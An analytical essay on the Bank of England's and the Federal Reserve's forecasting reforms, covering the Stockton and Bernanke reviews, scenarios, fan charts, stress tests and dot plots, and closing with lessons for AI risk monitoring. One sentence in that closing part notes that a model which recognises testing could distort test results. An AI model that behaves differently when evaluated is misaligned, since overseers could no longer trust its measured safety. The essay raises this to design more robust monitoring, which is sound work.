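The Bank of England has had three official reviews of its forecasting since the 2008 crisis. Bernanke's, in 2024, led to the biggest changes, but the Bank had heard several of his criticisms twelve years earlier.

### Two earlier reviews

The first reviewer, Stockton, was a former head of economic research at the Fed who spent about nine weeks at the Bank. His *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability* (2012) found that the MPC had kept predicting too much growth and too little inflation since the crisis began. Its one-year-ahead growth forecasts were 2.3 percentage points too high on average, against 1.6 for outside forecasters. Stockton also checked the probabilities the Bank attached to its forecasts. If they were right, growth should have landed in the lowest fifth of the forecast distribution about 20% of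 the time, but between 1999 and 2012 it did so more than 30% of the time.

Stockton thought the process was fundamentally sound, but he could see why the MPC was slow to change its mind. Staff began each round by updating the previous forecast, and little prompted a complete rethink. The search for a shared view tended to smooth over disagreements. The Bank also didn't analyse its errors in enough detail for him to judge whether its explanations were complete. He offered 21 options for change, including a separate staff forecast, published scenarios and better evaluation of past errors. None was a firm recommendation, and he saw nothing that needed urgent action.

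According to Lombardelli (2024), in *Managing the present, shaping the future*, the Bank tried publishing scenarios in 2015, one with lower oil prices in February and one with faster growth in the labour supply in May. It then stopped, but published scenarios again for particular risks in late 2021 and 2022.

Also in 2015, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office (a different body from the IMF office of the same name) reviewed the forecasts over a longer period and was the first to report the bias in the unemployment forecasts. The bias lasted for most of the next decade, even though the Bank knew about it.

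When Bernanke arrived, staff were still building each forecast by adjusting the last one. The Bank still had no systematic way to learn from its errors, and it used scenarios only occasionally. Stockton had worried that staff moved between jobs too quickly to gain experience, and Bernanke found that they often had to change fields to get promoted.

### Tools that nobody had time to fix

In 2012 Stockton thought the Bank's models compared well with those of other central banks, and its main model, COMPASS, was about a year old. By 2024 problems with the models and software had become much worse, and they were the most serious ones Bernanke found.

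COMPASS assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations never moved from 2%, and its forecasts tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. It had no detailed account of banks or energy. Staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rate changes, one of a central bank's main uses for a model.

The software was out of date too. Staff relied on a database of several million series, but finding or plotting one could take several steps and an extra program. They often had to copy results from one model to another by hand. The quarterly forecast left staff little time to fix these problems, and leaving them unfixed slowed the next forecast.

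This probably helps explain why Stockton's advice was hard to follow. Staff have to rerun the models with different inputs to produce a scenario or trace the causes of an old error, and the Bank's system made that difficult.

### Whose forecast was it?

The forecast combined staff analysis, the MPC's judgements and market interest rates, and members had no formal way to dissent from it. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* calls the result a mash-up that potentially no one believed in.

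Using market interest rates in the forecast caused trouble because investors read the forecast as a message about policy. If it showed inflation ending up below 2%, they could infer that the MPC considered those rates too high. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by an external MPC member, describes how the Committee sometimes adjusted its inflation forecast substantially to send the right signal. Errors in an adjusted forecast are harder to learn from because they may come from the adjustment rather than the economic analysis.

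The central forecast also took up most of the meeting time before a policy decision, leaving less time to discuss what would happen if it was wrong. It filled the Bank's public statements too. Bernanke found that four recent policy summaries averaged 920 words, about twice the length of those from other central banks.

### The 12 recommendations

Bernanke organised his recommendations around three aims, with a final one on how to carry them out.

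| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Better data, software and models | 1. Finish modernising the data software. 2. Give model maintenance its own staff and resources. 3. Replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. 4. Include expectations that can drift, wages and prices that affect each other, more detail on finance, housing and energy, a realistic account of how interest rates work, and closer attention to supply. |
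| Better support for decisions | 5. Report large errors and their causes, and discuss whether key assumptions need to change. 6. Reward staff for building expertise. 7. Add scenarios to the central forecast regularly. |
| Clearer communication | 8. Publish selected scenarios. 9. Put less emphasis on the central forecast, and warn readers when the MPC disagrees with its assumptions. 10. Shorten the policy summary. 11. Drop fan charts and explain uncertainty in other ways. |

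The twelfth recommendation was to make the changes in phases, starting with the tools, and to pay for extra resources. Bernanke left open the big questions of what should replace COMPASS and whether the MPC should publish its own forecast of interest rates.

### The first experiments with scenarios

The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations. In November 2024 Clare Lombardelli, its deputy governor for monetary policy, called the resulting programme the largest reform since the Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997. Staff had to move about three million data series to new software. They were also updating COMPASS and building a second large model to work alongside it. She expected the work to take "years not months".

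The MPC had already started to experiment, and that autumn it considered three cases for the economy. In the first, inflation faded as the shocks of 2021 and 2022 passed. In the second, which the published forecast used, inflation took longer to fade and needed tighter policy. In the third, wage and price setting had changed more permanently. Staff simulated the first and third cases, compared them with the data and worked out the interest rates that would suit each. They also asked what would happen if the MPC set policy for one case and another turned out to be true.

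That last question matters because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that low interest rates do no harm if inflation fades but 6 units of harm if it persists. High rates do 2 units of harm if it fades and 1 if it persists. If p is the chance that inflation persists, the expected harm is

low rates: 6p

high rates: 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p

High rates are better if p is above 2/7, or about 29%, so the MPC could think persistent inflation unlikely and still be right to choose them. Lombardelli reasoned similarly in her speech. She considered the risks of high and low inflation about equally likely, but worried more about high inflation because it could be more costly to bring down.

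The Bank's software could not produce a central forecast and full scenarios at the same time, so the simulations were too simple for the Bank to publish their numbers. This supports Bernanke's advice to fix the tools first.

### How the Bank uses scenarios now

By January 2026, the MPC had replaced its "best collective judgement" with a baseline that staff propose and a majority accepts. Members also began publishing individual paragraphs about their views. This partly meets Stockton's request for more visible disagreement, but makes it harder to tell what the Committee as a whole expects.

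In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of the conflict in the Middle East, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had resumed publishing a central forecast by July. The only recent precedent for omitting one was in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

The Bank of England's November 2026 report has a central forecast and two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, oil costs about 30% more than in the central forecast and gas a little over 50% more, and the rise in energy prices has a stronger effect on wages and other prices. In the other scenario, households and firms cut back, and weak demand prevents any such second-round effects. All three use the same market interest rates. Staff then use two policy rules to estimate how rates might need to differ. The last column of the table shows the results of one rule, a model that weighs inflation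 against spare capacity and large changes in interest rates.

| | Inflation, end of 2027 | Inflation, end of 2028 | Unemployment, end of 2028 | Average interest rate compared with central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 4.0% | 2.0% | 5.1% | – |
| Adverse inflation | 5.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | +0.7 points |
| Weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% | 5.5% | −0.5 points |

This is much more useful than a warning that risks are "on the upside", because readers can see what the Bank is worried about and roughly how it might respond. But the report gives neither scenario a probability, which the MPC would need for a calculation like the one above. The adverse scenario is also fairly mild by recent standards. It adds 1.5 percentage points to inflation at the end of 2027, whereas the largest error in the August 2021 forecast was more than five times that.

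### Did the fan charts survive?

A fan chart shows a forecast as coloured bands that widen into the future. The Bank expects the outcome to fall in the darkest band 30% of the time and somewhere within the fan 90% of the time. Staff set the width from past forecast errors, and the MPC could also make the fan lopsided if it thought the risks were. The Bank has traditionally used a distribution with one spread, σ₁, below the most likely outcome (the mode) and another, σ₂, above it. The average outcome, or mean, then differs from the mode:

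mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

If σ₁ is 1 point and σ₂ is 1.5 points, the mean is 0.4 points above the mode, and there is a 60% chance that inflation will be higher than the central line.

Stockton thought the fan charts were valuable and suggested simplifying them. Bernanke wanted to drop them because he found their conceptual foundations weak and saw little sign that the public noticed them. A lopsided fan also doesn't show what might push inflation up, whereas a scenario can. Taylor disagrees with Bernanke, and argues that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it and that a forecast without a fan looks more precise than it is.

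Although the Bank accepted Bernanke's recommendation to drop fan charts, its November 2026 report still has them for inflation, growth and unemployment. They now show only how large past errors have been, and the MPC no longer skews them to express a view about risks. Staff leave out errors from the pandemic, so the charts don't allow for another shock of that kind. Keeping fan charts alongside scenarios seems a reasonable compromise, since past errors are a guide to how wrong a forecast might be and scenarios give reasons it might be wrong.

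### Taylor's defence of the central forecast

Taylor's main argument is that every scenario starts from a baseline, even if the Bank doesn't publish it. If the baseline for inflation is 1 point too low, a scenario that adds 1.5 points to it will also be 1 point too low. He therefore thinks the move to scenarios makes a good central forecast more important. He also warns that if the Bank doesn't say which outcome it thinks is most likely, markets and commentators will offer their own view.

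Taylor uses the April 2026 scenarios as an example. They varied both the energy shock and the strength of second-round effects, with three settings for each. The Bank published only three of the nine combinations, and in those both factors became more severe together, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from each. Taylor showed all nine in his speech and found that the energy shock explained most of the variation in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. If he is right, the MPC could wait a year and still lack clear evidence of second-round effects.

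The Bank was able to produce a central forecast, because one of the nine was what it would normally have published as one. This is a convincing case for always making a central forecast, but the case for always publishing it is weaker, because a single forecast can mislead people when nobody has much confidence in it.

Taylor also criticises how the Bank makes its forecasts. Between February 2025 and February 2026 they were again wrong in one direction, this time overestimating inflation and underestimating spare capacity. He partly blames the use of market interest rates, which include a premium for risk and so can be higher than the rates investors expect. With rates that high, the model would predict that inflation would fall below 2%. The published forecasts had inflation ending close to 2%, which required an extra source of demand, such as a recovery in household spending, that didn't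 happen. Five overlapping forecasts are weak evidence of a lasting bias, but the mechanism is plausible. Taylor would rather use interest rates from a staff model, as Sweden's central bank does. In November 2026 the Bank of England was still using market rates.

### A regular report on the Bank's own errors

In January 2026, more than 13 years after Stockton asked for more systematic evaluation, the Bank of England published the first in a planned series of regular forecast evaluations. Staff also released the data and Python code behind it, so anyone can rerun the tests or see how another model would have done with the figures available at the time.

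Public code is useful partly because evaluators' choices affect the results. Since August 2021, for example, the typical error in the Bank's estimates of current growth has been 0.5 points measured against the first official figures and 1.4 points against revised ones. The Bank uses figures published three years after the event where they exist, and outsiders can use the code to check whether a different choice would change its conclusions.

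Bank staff still evaluate their own forecasts, and they scored only the central forecasts, not the fan charts or scenarios. Lombardelli had wanted the evaluations to check whether the scenarios captured risks that the baseline missed. As the Bank relies more on scenarios, an evaluation limited to central forecasts will cover less of what it tells the public. The Bank published no central forecast for April 2026, so there is none to score.

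Staff had already started to act on the errors of recent years. Besides updating COMPASS, they now assume in their policy analysis that interest rates affect the economy faster, and they review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. In June 2026, however, Taylor was still calling for the second large model that Lombardelli had promised and a better model of the labour market, where the evaluation had found the clearest weaknesses.

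In his foreword to the evaluation, Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, calls it one of many steps in a process of learning. He argues that people should judge the MPC by whether it meets the inflation target, since forecasts are only a means to that end. He is right that no final model will make errors disappear. But an open-ended programme can drift, as the Bank's response to Stockton did, so it needs dates for particular improvements.

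### What did the review leave out?

In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) welcomed the review, which they thought exposed "deep-seated failings" in diplomatic language, and they identified further failings. Their essay appeared in *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, a collection of responses by economists who follow the Bank. In their Economics Observatory article, they argued that the Bank called the inflation of 2021 and 2022 temporary because it relied too heavily on expectations being stable.

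Bernanke's fourth recommendation deals with that criticism. The critics' deeper objection is that models like COMPASS fail when long-run averages shift. Bernanke said choosing a model was outside his remit, and the Bank has kept COMPASS at the centre of its forecasts. The second model may help if it makes different assumptions and the MPC pays attention when the two disagree.

Neither Stockton nor Bernanke set out to judge the MPC's interest rate decisions, so it is unclear how much a better forecast would have changed them. Even with a perfect forecast of 11% inflation, a committee might have disagreed about how much unemployment to accept to prevent it.

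### Are the forecasts or decisions any better?

There is no good evidence yet that the forecasts have improved. In February 2026 the Bank forecast inflation of 2.0% for April, but the actual figure was 2.8%. Taylor attributes almost all of the difference to energy prices, which rose after the conflict began, so this error is weak evidence of how well the new models work.

Judging the reforms by accuracy alone would take a very long time. Suppose they reduce the typical error by a quarter. If errors follow a normal distribution, the Bank would need roughly 95 independent errors from before the reforms and 95 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Forecasts one year ahead provide only about one independent error a year. Comparing the Bank with outside forecasters would be much faster, because both face the same shocks and most of the random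 error cancels out. If the two started out equally accurate and their errors kept the 0.97 correlation that Bernanke found, about 11 pairs of errors would be enough.

Decisions are even harder to assess. The MPC made its first post-pandemic interest rate increase in December 2021, when inflation was already above 5%. In November 2026 it acted before second-round effects had clearly appeared, partly because waiting for conclusive evidence could make those effects more likely. The MPC seems to have learned from the earlier episode, although interest rates were also already much higher in 2026.

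The Bank may also have overcorrected. It based its November 2026 estimate of second-round effects on a period when households were paying close attention to inflation. Taylor had warned in June against "recency bias", because the economy was much weaker than in 2022. By the autumn, higher energy costs had fed through to other prices less than the Bank had projected in July. If second-round effects never appear, it will be hard to tell whether the rate rise prevented them or was unnecessary.

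### What could an AI monitoring body copy?

It could publish regular evaluations of its own forecasts, with the data and code, and compare those forecasts with ones that others made at the same time. It could record a central forecast even when it publishes only scenarios, so that it has a forecast to score later. It could also give some staff the job of maintaining its tests and models, and protect their time from report deadlines.

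## How did the Federal Reserve change its forecasting and monitoring?

After 2021, Fed staff reviewed their own forecasts and changed their methods as errors appeared, whereas the Bank of England asked an outsider, Bernanke, to review its forecasting. The Fed had made bigger changes after 2008, when it began to monitor the financial system as a whole. In 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, questioned whether policymakers should publish projections in their present form.

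### Looking for weak points in the financial system

In 2010 the Fed's Board created a staff office for financial stability, which later became a division. Its economists distinguish between shocks, such as a fall in house prices, and vulnerabilities, which determine how much damage a shock does. They look for overpriced assets, heavy borrowing by households and businesses, financial firms with too little capital, and funding that lenders can withdraw at short notice. The Fed has published their assessment in a *Financial Stability Report* since November 2018, usually twice a year.

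Economists are bad at predicting when a shock will come, but with the right data they can measure in advance how much a firm depends on overnight loans. However, a list of such vulnerabilities has no dates or probabilities, so nobody can later calculate a forecast error for it.

### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates how much damage a particular shock would do. *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (Barr, 2023), a speech by the Fed's then head of bank supervision, traces the Fed's tests to the winter of 2008–09, when markets had lost confidence in banks and nobody knew how large the losses would be. Regulators tested the 19 largest American banking groups, published the results and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. A 2010 law then made regular tests compulsory.

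Fed staff start by writing a scenario, which is a quarterly path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Banks supply data on their loans and securities, and the Fed's models estimate each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. Leaving out taxes and dividends, the bank's capital ratio at any point is

capital ratio = (C + income − losses) / A

where C is the capital it started with and A is its assets, weighted by how risky they are. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of weighted assets starts at 12%. If it earns $4 billion and loses $7 billion, the ratio falls to 9%. Roughly speaking, the Fed then requires the bank to hold those 3 points on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%, so that it could go through the scenario and still meet the minimum.

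In the 2022 test, the banks' combined ratio fell from 12.4% to a low of 9.7%. The Federal Reserve (2022) concluded that the banks could absorb more than $600 billion in losses and keep lending.

In the Fed's severe stress-test scenario for 2026, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Fed emphasised that its scenarios are not "forecasts". A supervisor can want to know which banks would survive 10% unemployment even if it thinks that level very unlikely.

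Stress testing avoids only part of the forecasting problem. The models that estimate loan losses from unemployment rely on past relationships, which can stop holding. Somebody also has to choose the scenario.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong scenario

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds while interest rates were low. It and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic failed in May. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed all three failures, to varying degrees, on excessive interest-rate risk and too much reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw quickly when a bank seems to be in trouble.

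Stress tests almost always assumed a downturn in which interest rates fell to zero, according to CU Times (2023). Bonds gain value when rates fall, so in those tests the bonds that ruined Silicon Valley Bank would have seemed to protect it. For example, if a bank buys a ten-year bond that pays the market rate of 1.5% a year, the bond gains about 7% of its value if the market rate falls to 0.75%, but loses about 20% if the rate rises to 4%.

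The Federal Reserve (2022) built its 2022 scenario around a severe global recession, with extra stress in commercial property and corporate debt. But the American Bankers Association (2022) pointed out that unemployment was 3.6% in May 2022, compared with 8.1% in the scenario, and that interest rates had already far exceeded the scenario's values.

The Fed had tested banks against rising interest rates before. CU Times reports that the 2013 and 2015 tests included a mild recession with inflation above 4% and short-term Treasury yields rising quickly to 2.5%. In the 2015 version, rates then rose by nearly 3 more points over two years, to about the level they reached in 2023. All 31 banks passed. But the results covered only the assets the banks held at the time, and some banks later invested heavily in long-dated bonds at very low rates.

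A better stress-test scenario probably would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown so quickly that it was not due to take the Fed's test until 2024. Its depositors also withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits, and a test of capital over nine quarters is not designed to detect the risk of a run. Fed supervisors had already criticised how the bank managed its interest-rate risk and liquidity, so acting sooner on those concerns might have helped more. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that stress tests aren't the right tool for every risk, but also noted that the structure of the Fed's main scenario had changed little in a decade.

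Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* reports that Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, admitted in June 2023 that it is hard to resist the "tendency to fight the last war". Barr wanted several exploratory scenarios. According to American Banker, he observed that Silicon Valley Bank had failed without high unemployment, collapsing house prices or falling rates, which the severe scenario usually includes.

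The Fed had announced a first exploratory scenario a month before the bank failed. Banking Dive describes it as a test of whether the trading books of the eight largest banks could withstand inflation and rising rates. More scenarios followed in 2024. The Fed does not use them to set capital requirements, so it can try unusual cases more easily, but a bank that does badly may not have to change anything.

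### Should banks know the test in advance?

In 2024 the Fed faced a lawsuit over its stress tests. Hintze (2026) reports the complaint that opaque models led to volatile and sometimes unfair results. In October 2025 the Fed proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board voted six to one in September 2026 to seek comment on both every year and to average results over two years.

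Outside economists need to see a model to find its mistakes. But a bank that can see the model can also move into assets whose risks the model understates, which will improve its score more than its safety. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and a good reason to keep some scenarios secret until the test begins. The Fed could still publish everything afterwards.

Averaging has a similar trade-off. If a bank's true risk stays the same and each year's result contains independent noise, averaging two years of results halves the typical change from one year to the next. But if the true risk rises by 2 points, the average rises by only 1 point in the first year.

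### What did staff repair after 2021?

The table lists the main repairs to the staff's inflation forecasts that Peneva and colleagues describe.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Staff assumed that unusual price changes in particular categories would soon fade or cancel out. | They forecast goods, housing and other services separately beyond the near term, then combined them. |
| The unemployment gap did not capture shortages of parts and goods. | They followed port congestion, delivery times, shipping costs and reported shortages. |
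| Official housing inflation responds slowly to rents on new leases. | They added a model based on market rents. |
| Staff treated wage growth that their models couldn't explain as a passing error. | From the end of 2021, they let it raise the price forecast and fade only gradually. |
| The assumed inflation trend stayed fixed whatever inflation did. | From December 2021 to the end of 2023, they let it respond to actual inflation. |

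Market rents are probably the most reliable of the new indicators, because official housing inflation lags behind them as leases gradually renew. Suppose rents on new leases jump by 12% and stay there, and a twelfth of tenants renew each month. The average rent that tenants pay then rises by about 1% of its original level each month for a year, so a forecaster who sees the jump knows a lot about next year's official figure. US market rents for single-family homes were rising fastest in early 2022, and official housing inflation peaked about a year later.

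Shortages are harder to use. A queue of ships outside a port shows that goods are scarce now, but to forecast inflation the staff also had to predict how long the queue would last. Some figures were also ambiguous. Staff watched retailers' margins (the gap between what shops pay for goods and what they charge) for signs of excess demand, but margins can also widen because shops are paying higher wages.

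The change to the trend is easiest to see in a simple rule:

π*ₜ = π*ₜ₋₁ + g(πₜ − π*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is inflation, π* is its assumed trend, and g sets how strongly the trend responds to inflation. If the trend is 2%, inflation is 5% and g is 0.05, the trend rises to 2.15%. If g is zero, the trend never moves. The staff's rule also pulled the trend back to 2% in the long run, and their projected trend peaked at only 2.3%. They meant the rule as a hedge against the risk that some of the inflation would last. Once inflation had fallen, they went back to a constant trend.

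### Will the repairs work next time?

Peneva and her co-authors think the new tools will help if the economy suffers similar shocks to supply chains and the workforce. They are less confident that the lessons apply more widely. Researchers are trying to explain a single extreme episode, and almost any indicator that rose sharply in 2021 can seem to explain it.

One published model measures supply disruption by Google searches for "shortages". This measure varied meaningfully only during the pandemic, so it can't be tested on any other period. In another well-known measure, energy and used car prices account for 95% of the variation. These prices are not easy to forecast, and the next disruption may not involve either of them.

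The staff had drawn too broad a lesson from the Great Recession, when inflation stayed fairly stable despite big swings in commodity prices and economic activity. The pandemic showed that this isn't always so. The staff have therefore kept their basic framework and use the new indicators to judge when to depart from it. That seems sensible, but nobody will know how well it works until the next large shock.

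### What did the 2025 review change?

The staff prepared their retrospective for the FOMC's 2025 review of its strategy. That review changed the Committee's policy aims more than its forecasting methods. In 2020 the Committee had adopted "flexible average inflation targeting", which meant that after a period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time, so that inflation averaged close to 2%.

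The Committee never stated the period over which inflation should average 2%, or how far above 2% it could go. If inflation had been 1.5% for four years, either 2.5% for the next four years or 3% for the next two would bring the average to 2%. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether 3% inflation in 2021 was a success or an early warning. The pledge was also one-sided, because the Committee did not promise to make up for inflation above 2%.

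Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) argues that this asymmetry probably delayed the Fed's response in 2021. The asymmetry can't have been the main reason for the forecast errors, since central banks with ordinary inflation targets made errors of similar size. The Committee dropped the make-up pledge in 2025, a decision the commentary supports. But the new strategy is no clearer about how the Committee will respond when inflation misses the target.

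The Committee also discussed its communications in the summer of 2025 but left the quarterly projections to a later review.

### Warsh's five task forces

Warsh chaired his first FOMC meeting in June 2026. He encouraged his colleagues to submit projections but declined to submit one himself. At his press conference, he said a projection was "not helpful in the conduct of policy" for him, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He also announced task forces on communications, data, inflation frameworks, productivity and jobs, and the Fed's balance sheet (its holdings of bonds and the bank reserves that fund them). None of the task forces will review the 2% inflation target.

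Outside advisers co-lead the task forces with support from Fed staff, and the FOMC decides what to do with their proposals. ABC News' *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Raj Chetty and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King among the advisers. King co-leads the communications group, according to 杨's *美联储主席沃什重磅出手*. Warsh also knows the British system, because he reviewed the Bank of England's communications in 2014.

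The data group may have the hardest job. Warsh complained about old-fashioned surveys with poor response rates and figures that become useful only on their third revision. He wants the Fed to learn from the real-time data that companies use. According to the Brookings commentary, faster price data probably wouldn't help much in estimating inflation's trend, because sampling error causes only a few per cent of the variation in measured inflation around that trend. Most of the rest is attributed to real changes in the prices of some goods relative to others. If sampling error's share were 4%, eliminating it would make the typical deviation from trend only about 2% smaller.

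The commentary argues that the Fed needs data on quantities. If a dealer sells more cars at higher prices, demand has probably risen, while fewer sales at higher prices suggest a shortage. No US statistical agency systematically records the price and quantity of the same transaction. Private data from shop scanners can help, but mostly for goods sold at a checkout.

Warsh hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of 2026. None appears to have published findings by early December. The productivity and jobs group held a conference on 16 November, which Warsh opened.

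### Do published projections tie policymakers' hands?

The best-known part of the Fed's quarterly projections is the "dot plot", a chart with one anonymous dot for each policymaker's view of the right interest rate. According to Fortune (2026), Warsh objects to tools like the dot plot because he fears they hold the Fed to a predetermined course when it should respond to events. A policymaker who has published a forecast may hesitate to abandon it. Investors may also treat the forecast as a promise and lose money if the Fed changes its mind.

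Warsh himself gave some evidence against this. He joked that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers, and said they did not feel bound by them. Each dot is the path a policymaker considers most likely, which can still have less than a 50% chance of being right. The Fed's recent record also suggests that dots are easy to abandon. In December 2021 the median dot for the end of 2022 was a policy rate of 0.9%, but the Committee had raised the rate to more than 4% by then.

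A stated commitment is more likely to cause delay than the dots, which are policymakers' individual interest rate projections. In September 2020 the FOMC said it expected to keep rates near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation was at 2% and on track to exceed it for some time. It did not raise rates until March 2022. Bad inflation forecasts could explain much of that delay, but the statement was far closer to a promise than any dot. The Committee removed this kind of guidance from its policy statement in June 2026 but kept the dots.

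Warsh's other objection is harder to dismiss. He thinks market prices may be the Fed's most important source of information, and that they tell it little if investors only repeat what the Fed has said. Suppose the interest rate that markets expect is

m = wF + (1 − w)x

where F is the Fed's published projection, x is what investors would expect on their own, and w is the weight they give the Fed. If F is 4%, x is 5% and w is 0.8, the Fed sees a market rate of 4.2%. Investors disagree with it by a full point, but the price shows a gap of only 0.2 points. The Fed could work back to 5% if it knew w, but it doesn't.

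That argument applies mainly to interest rate projections. The Fed could stop publishing those and still publish each policymaker's inflation and unemployment forecasts, although investors would try to infer the rate projections from them.

The argument for publishing forecasts is that it makes the Fed accountable. The public can see the eight upward revisions of 2021 and 2022 only because the Fed published every round of forecasts. Money and Banking warns that abolishing the dot plot before something better replaces it would only reduce accountability. The Brookings commentary, a condensed version of the same series, recommends that the Fed publish more by naming each participant, showing each person's interest-rate path next to their economic forecast, and adding scenarios. At present, if one policymaker projects a 4% rate because of strong growth and another because of stubborn inflation,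 the public can't tell which is which.

The commentary also recommends publishing a track record for estimates of unobservable quantities, such as the gap between actual and potential output. Over three decades, real-time estimates of that gap had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters.

Attaching policymakers' names to their forecasts would make the record more useful, but it could also make them more cautious. If Levy was right that a regional Fed president risked losing influence by projecting 5% inflation in 2021, being named would have increased that risk.

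*The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026) cites the Fed's poor record as part of the case for dropping the dot plot, which Hoffman considers more trouble than it is worth. But a poor record is also a reason to keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. Delayed publication might meet both concerns. Policymakers would submit dated forecasts every quarter, and the Fed would release them a year or two later, when they could no longer move markets. The public would have to wait to judge them, though, and some of the policymakers might have left by then.

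### Washington and London compared

In the spring of 2026, both the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had doubts about relying on a single forecast. In April the Bank of England replaced its central forecast with three scenarios. In June Warsh withheld his projection and offered nothing in its place, although the Fed's other 18 policymakers still published theirs.

The Bank of England has generally responded to its errors by publishing more about its forecasts, and Bernanke's numbered recommendations make it easier to see what the Bank has and hasn't done. The Fed staff's retrospective is unusually frank, but it covers one episode, and outsiders still can't download the staff's full forecasts from 2022. Warsh's task forces can look at a wider range of problems, including the quality of official data, but they have not yet given outsiders a list of promises to check.

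The FOMC is probably too big to adopt an agreed baseline like the Bank's, but the Fed could copy the Bank's regular evaluations, which don't require policymakers to agree.

### Ideas for AI developers and regulators

An AI developer could test its safeguards against a severe scenario without first agreeing on how likely that scenario is. It could regularly add a scenario that contradicts its usual assumptions, such as one in which a skill it considers harmless becomes dangerous. When it makes an emergency adjustment to a forecast, it could write down what evidence would justify removing the adjustment. A regulator could bring fast-growing developers into its tests before they become large. It could also collect dated forecasts from named experts and publish them after a delay.

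## What should an AI warning system take from this, and what does not transfer?

An AI developer or a government institute could build a warning system from methods that worked for central banks, or that might have prevented their worst mistakes. No central bank has tried these methods on AI, so the case for each one depends on how closely monitoring AI risk resembles economic forecasting in the ways that matter for that method.

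### Forecasts that somebody can score

An AI warning system needs a dated forecast for every indicator. The claim that biology scores will probably keep rising is too vague to check. A usable forecast might give a 50% chance that by June 2027 the best model will complete at least 40% of a fixed set of laboratory-planning tasks, given ten attempts and a code editor. Outsiders could count the Fed policymakers' eight upward revisions only because the policymakers had answered the same question about the same year in every round.

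Monitors also need an archive of what they knew when they made each forecast. Peneva and colleagues organised their review of the Fed staff's errors around a timeline of what the staff knew. In October 2021, for example, the available figures showed US job growth slowing noticeably, but later revisions removed much of the slowdown. Anyone judging the staff by the revised figures would think they had ignored a strong labour market that they couldn't yet see.

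AI test results change too, for instance when testers find faulty questions or learn that the answers were in a model's training data. The archive should therefore hold the original scores, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and, if the developer can store it securely, the model itself.

Some forecasts will be too sensitive to publish immediately. A developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file that changes if anyone alters a word. When the developer releases the file two years later, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original. The developer would have to promise to release every file, because otherwise it could publish ten hashes and later reveal only the forecast that came true.

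### A yearly report of errors

The Bank of England allows for three sources of forecast error that don't necessarily mean its model was wrong: data that statisticians later revised, conditioning assumptions that turned out wrong, and shocks that arrived after the forecast. AI monitors could likewise allow for corrected test scores, wrong assumptions about tools and computing power, and surprises such as a new training method. Any remaining error is a reason to examine the forecasting model.

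The report should also compare the forecasts with a simple extension of the past trend. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings:

e = log₂(outcome / forecast)

Suppose forecasters expect METR's time horizon to reach 30 hours by the end of the year, the simple trend gives 40 hours, and the outcome is 60. The forecasters were too low by one doubling and the trend by about 0.6 of a doubling, so their judgement made the forecast worse than the trend alone.

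One result like this proves little. The comparison is also easy to rig, because someone who fits the trend afterwards can choose the starting date that makes the forecasters look good. The monitors should therefore write down the fitting rule in advance.

A yearly report suits the public, but the monitors need to check more often. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between reports.

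### Indicators with different weaknesses

The Bank of England and outside forecasters made similar forecasts that turned out to be wrong, so AI monitors should look for indicators that would fail for different reasons.

Suppose three alarms each miss 20% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of dangerous models get past all three. But if half of each alarm's misses have a common cause, such as testers who give models too few tools, about 10% get past all three, and a fourth alarm with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

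A monitor might combine automated tests, trials with human volunteers, figures on how much research AI does inside the company, and incident reports. A model that recognises when it is being tested could distort the results of the automated tests and perhaps the volunteer trials, but incident reports have other problems, such as people not reporting what happened.

More alarms also mean more false alarms. If each goes off for 10% of safe models, again independently, at least one of the three will go off for 27% of them. The monitors could respond to a single alarm with more testing and use the expensive safeguards only when at least two go off.

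### Scenarios that could break the plan

In their adverse scenario of March 2021, the Fed staff considered the right danger but made it far too small. AI monitors could avoid this mistake by setting their severe scenario at least as far from their forecast as their largest past error. METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time has fallen from 7 months to about 3.5, so a severe scenario should assume progress at least twice as fast as expected. This is a minimum, because the record is short and the next surprise could be larger.

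Some scenarios should contradict the usual assumptions, as rising interest rates did for Silicon Valley Bank. For example, a foreign government might steal the model, or a filter that has worked for a year might stop working. For each scenario, staff should work out which safeguards would be ready and who would be available to respond.

### Reviewers who can see the evidence

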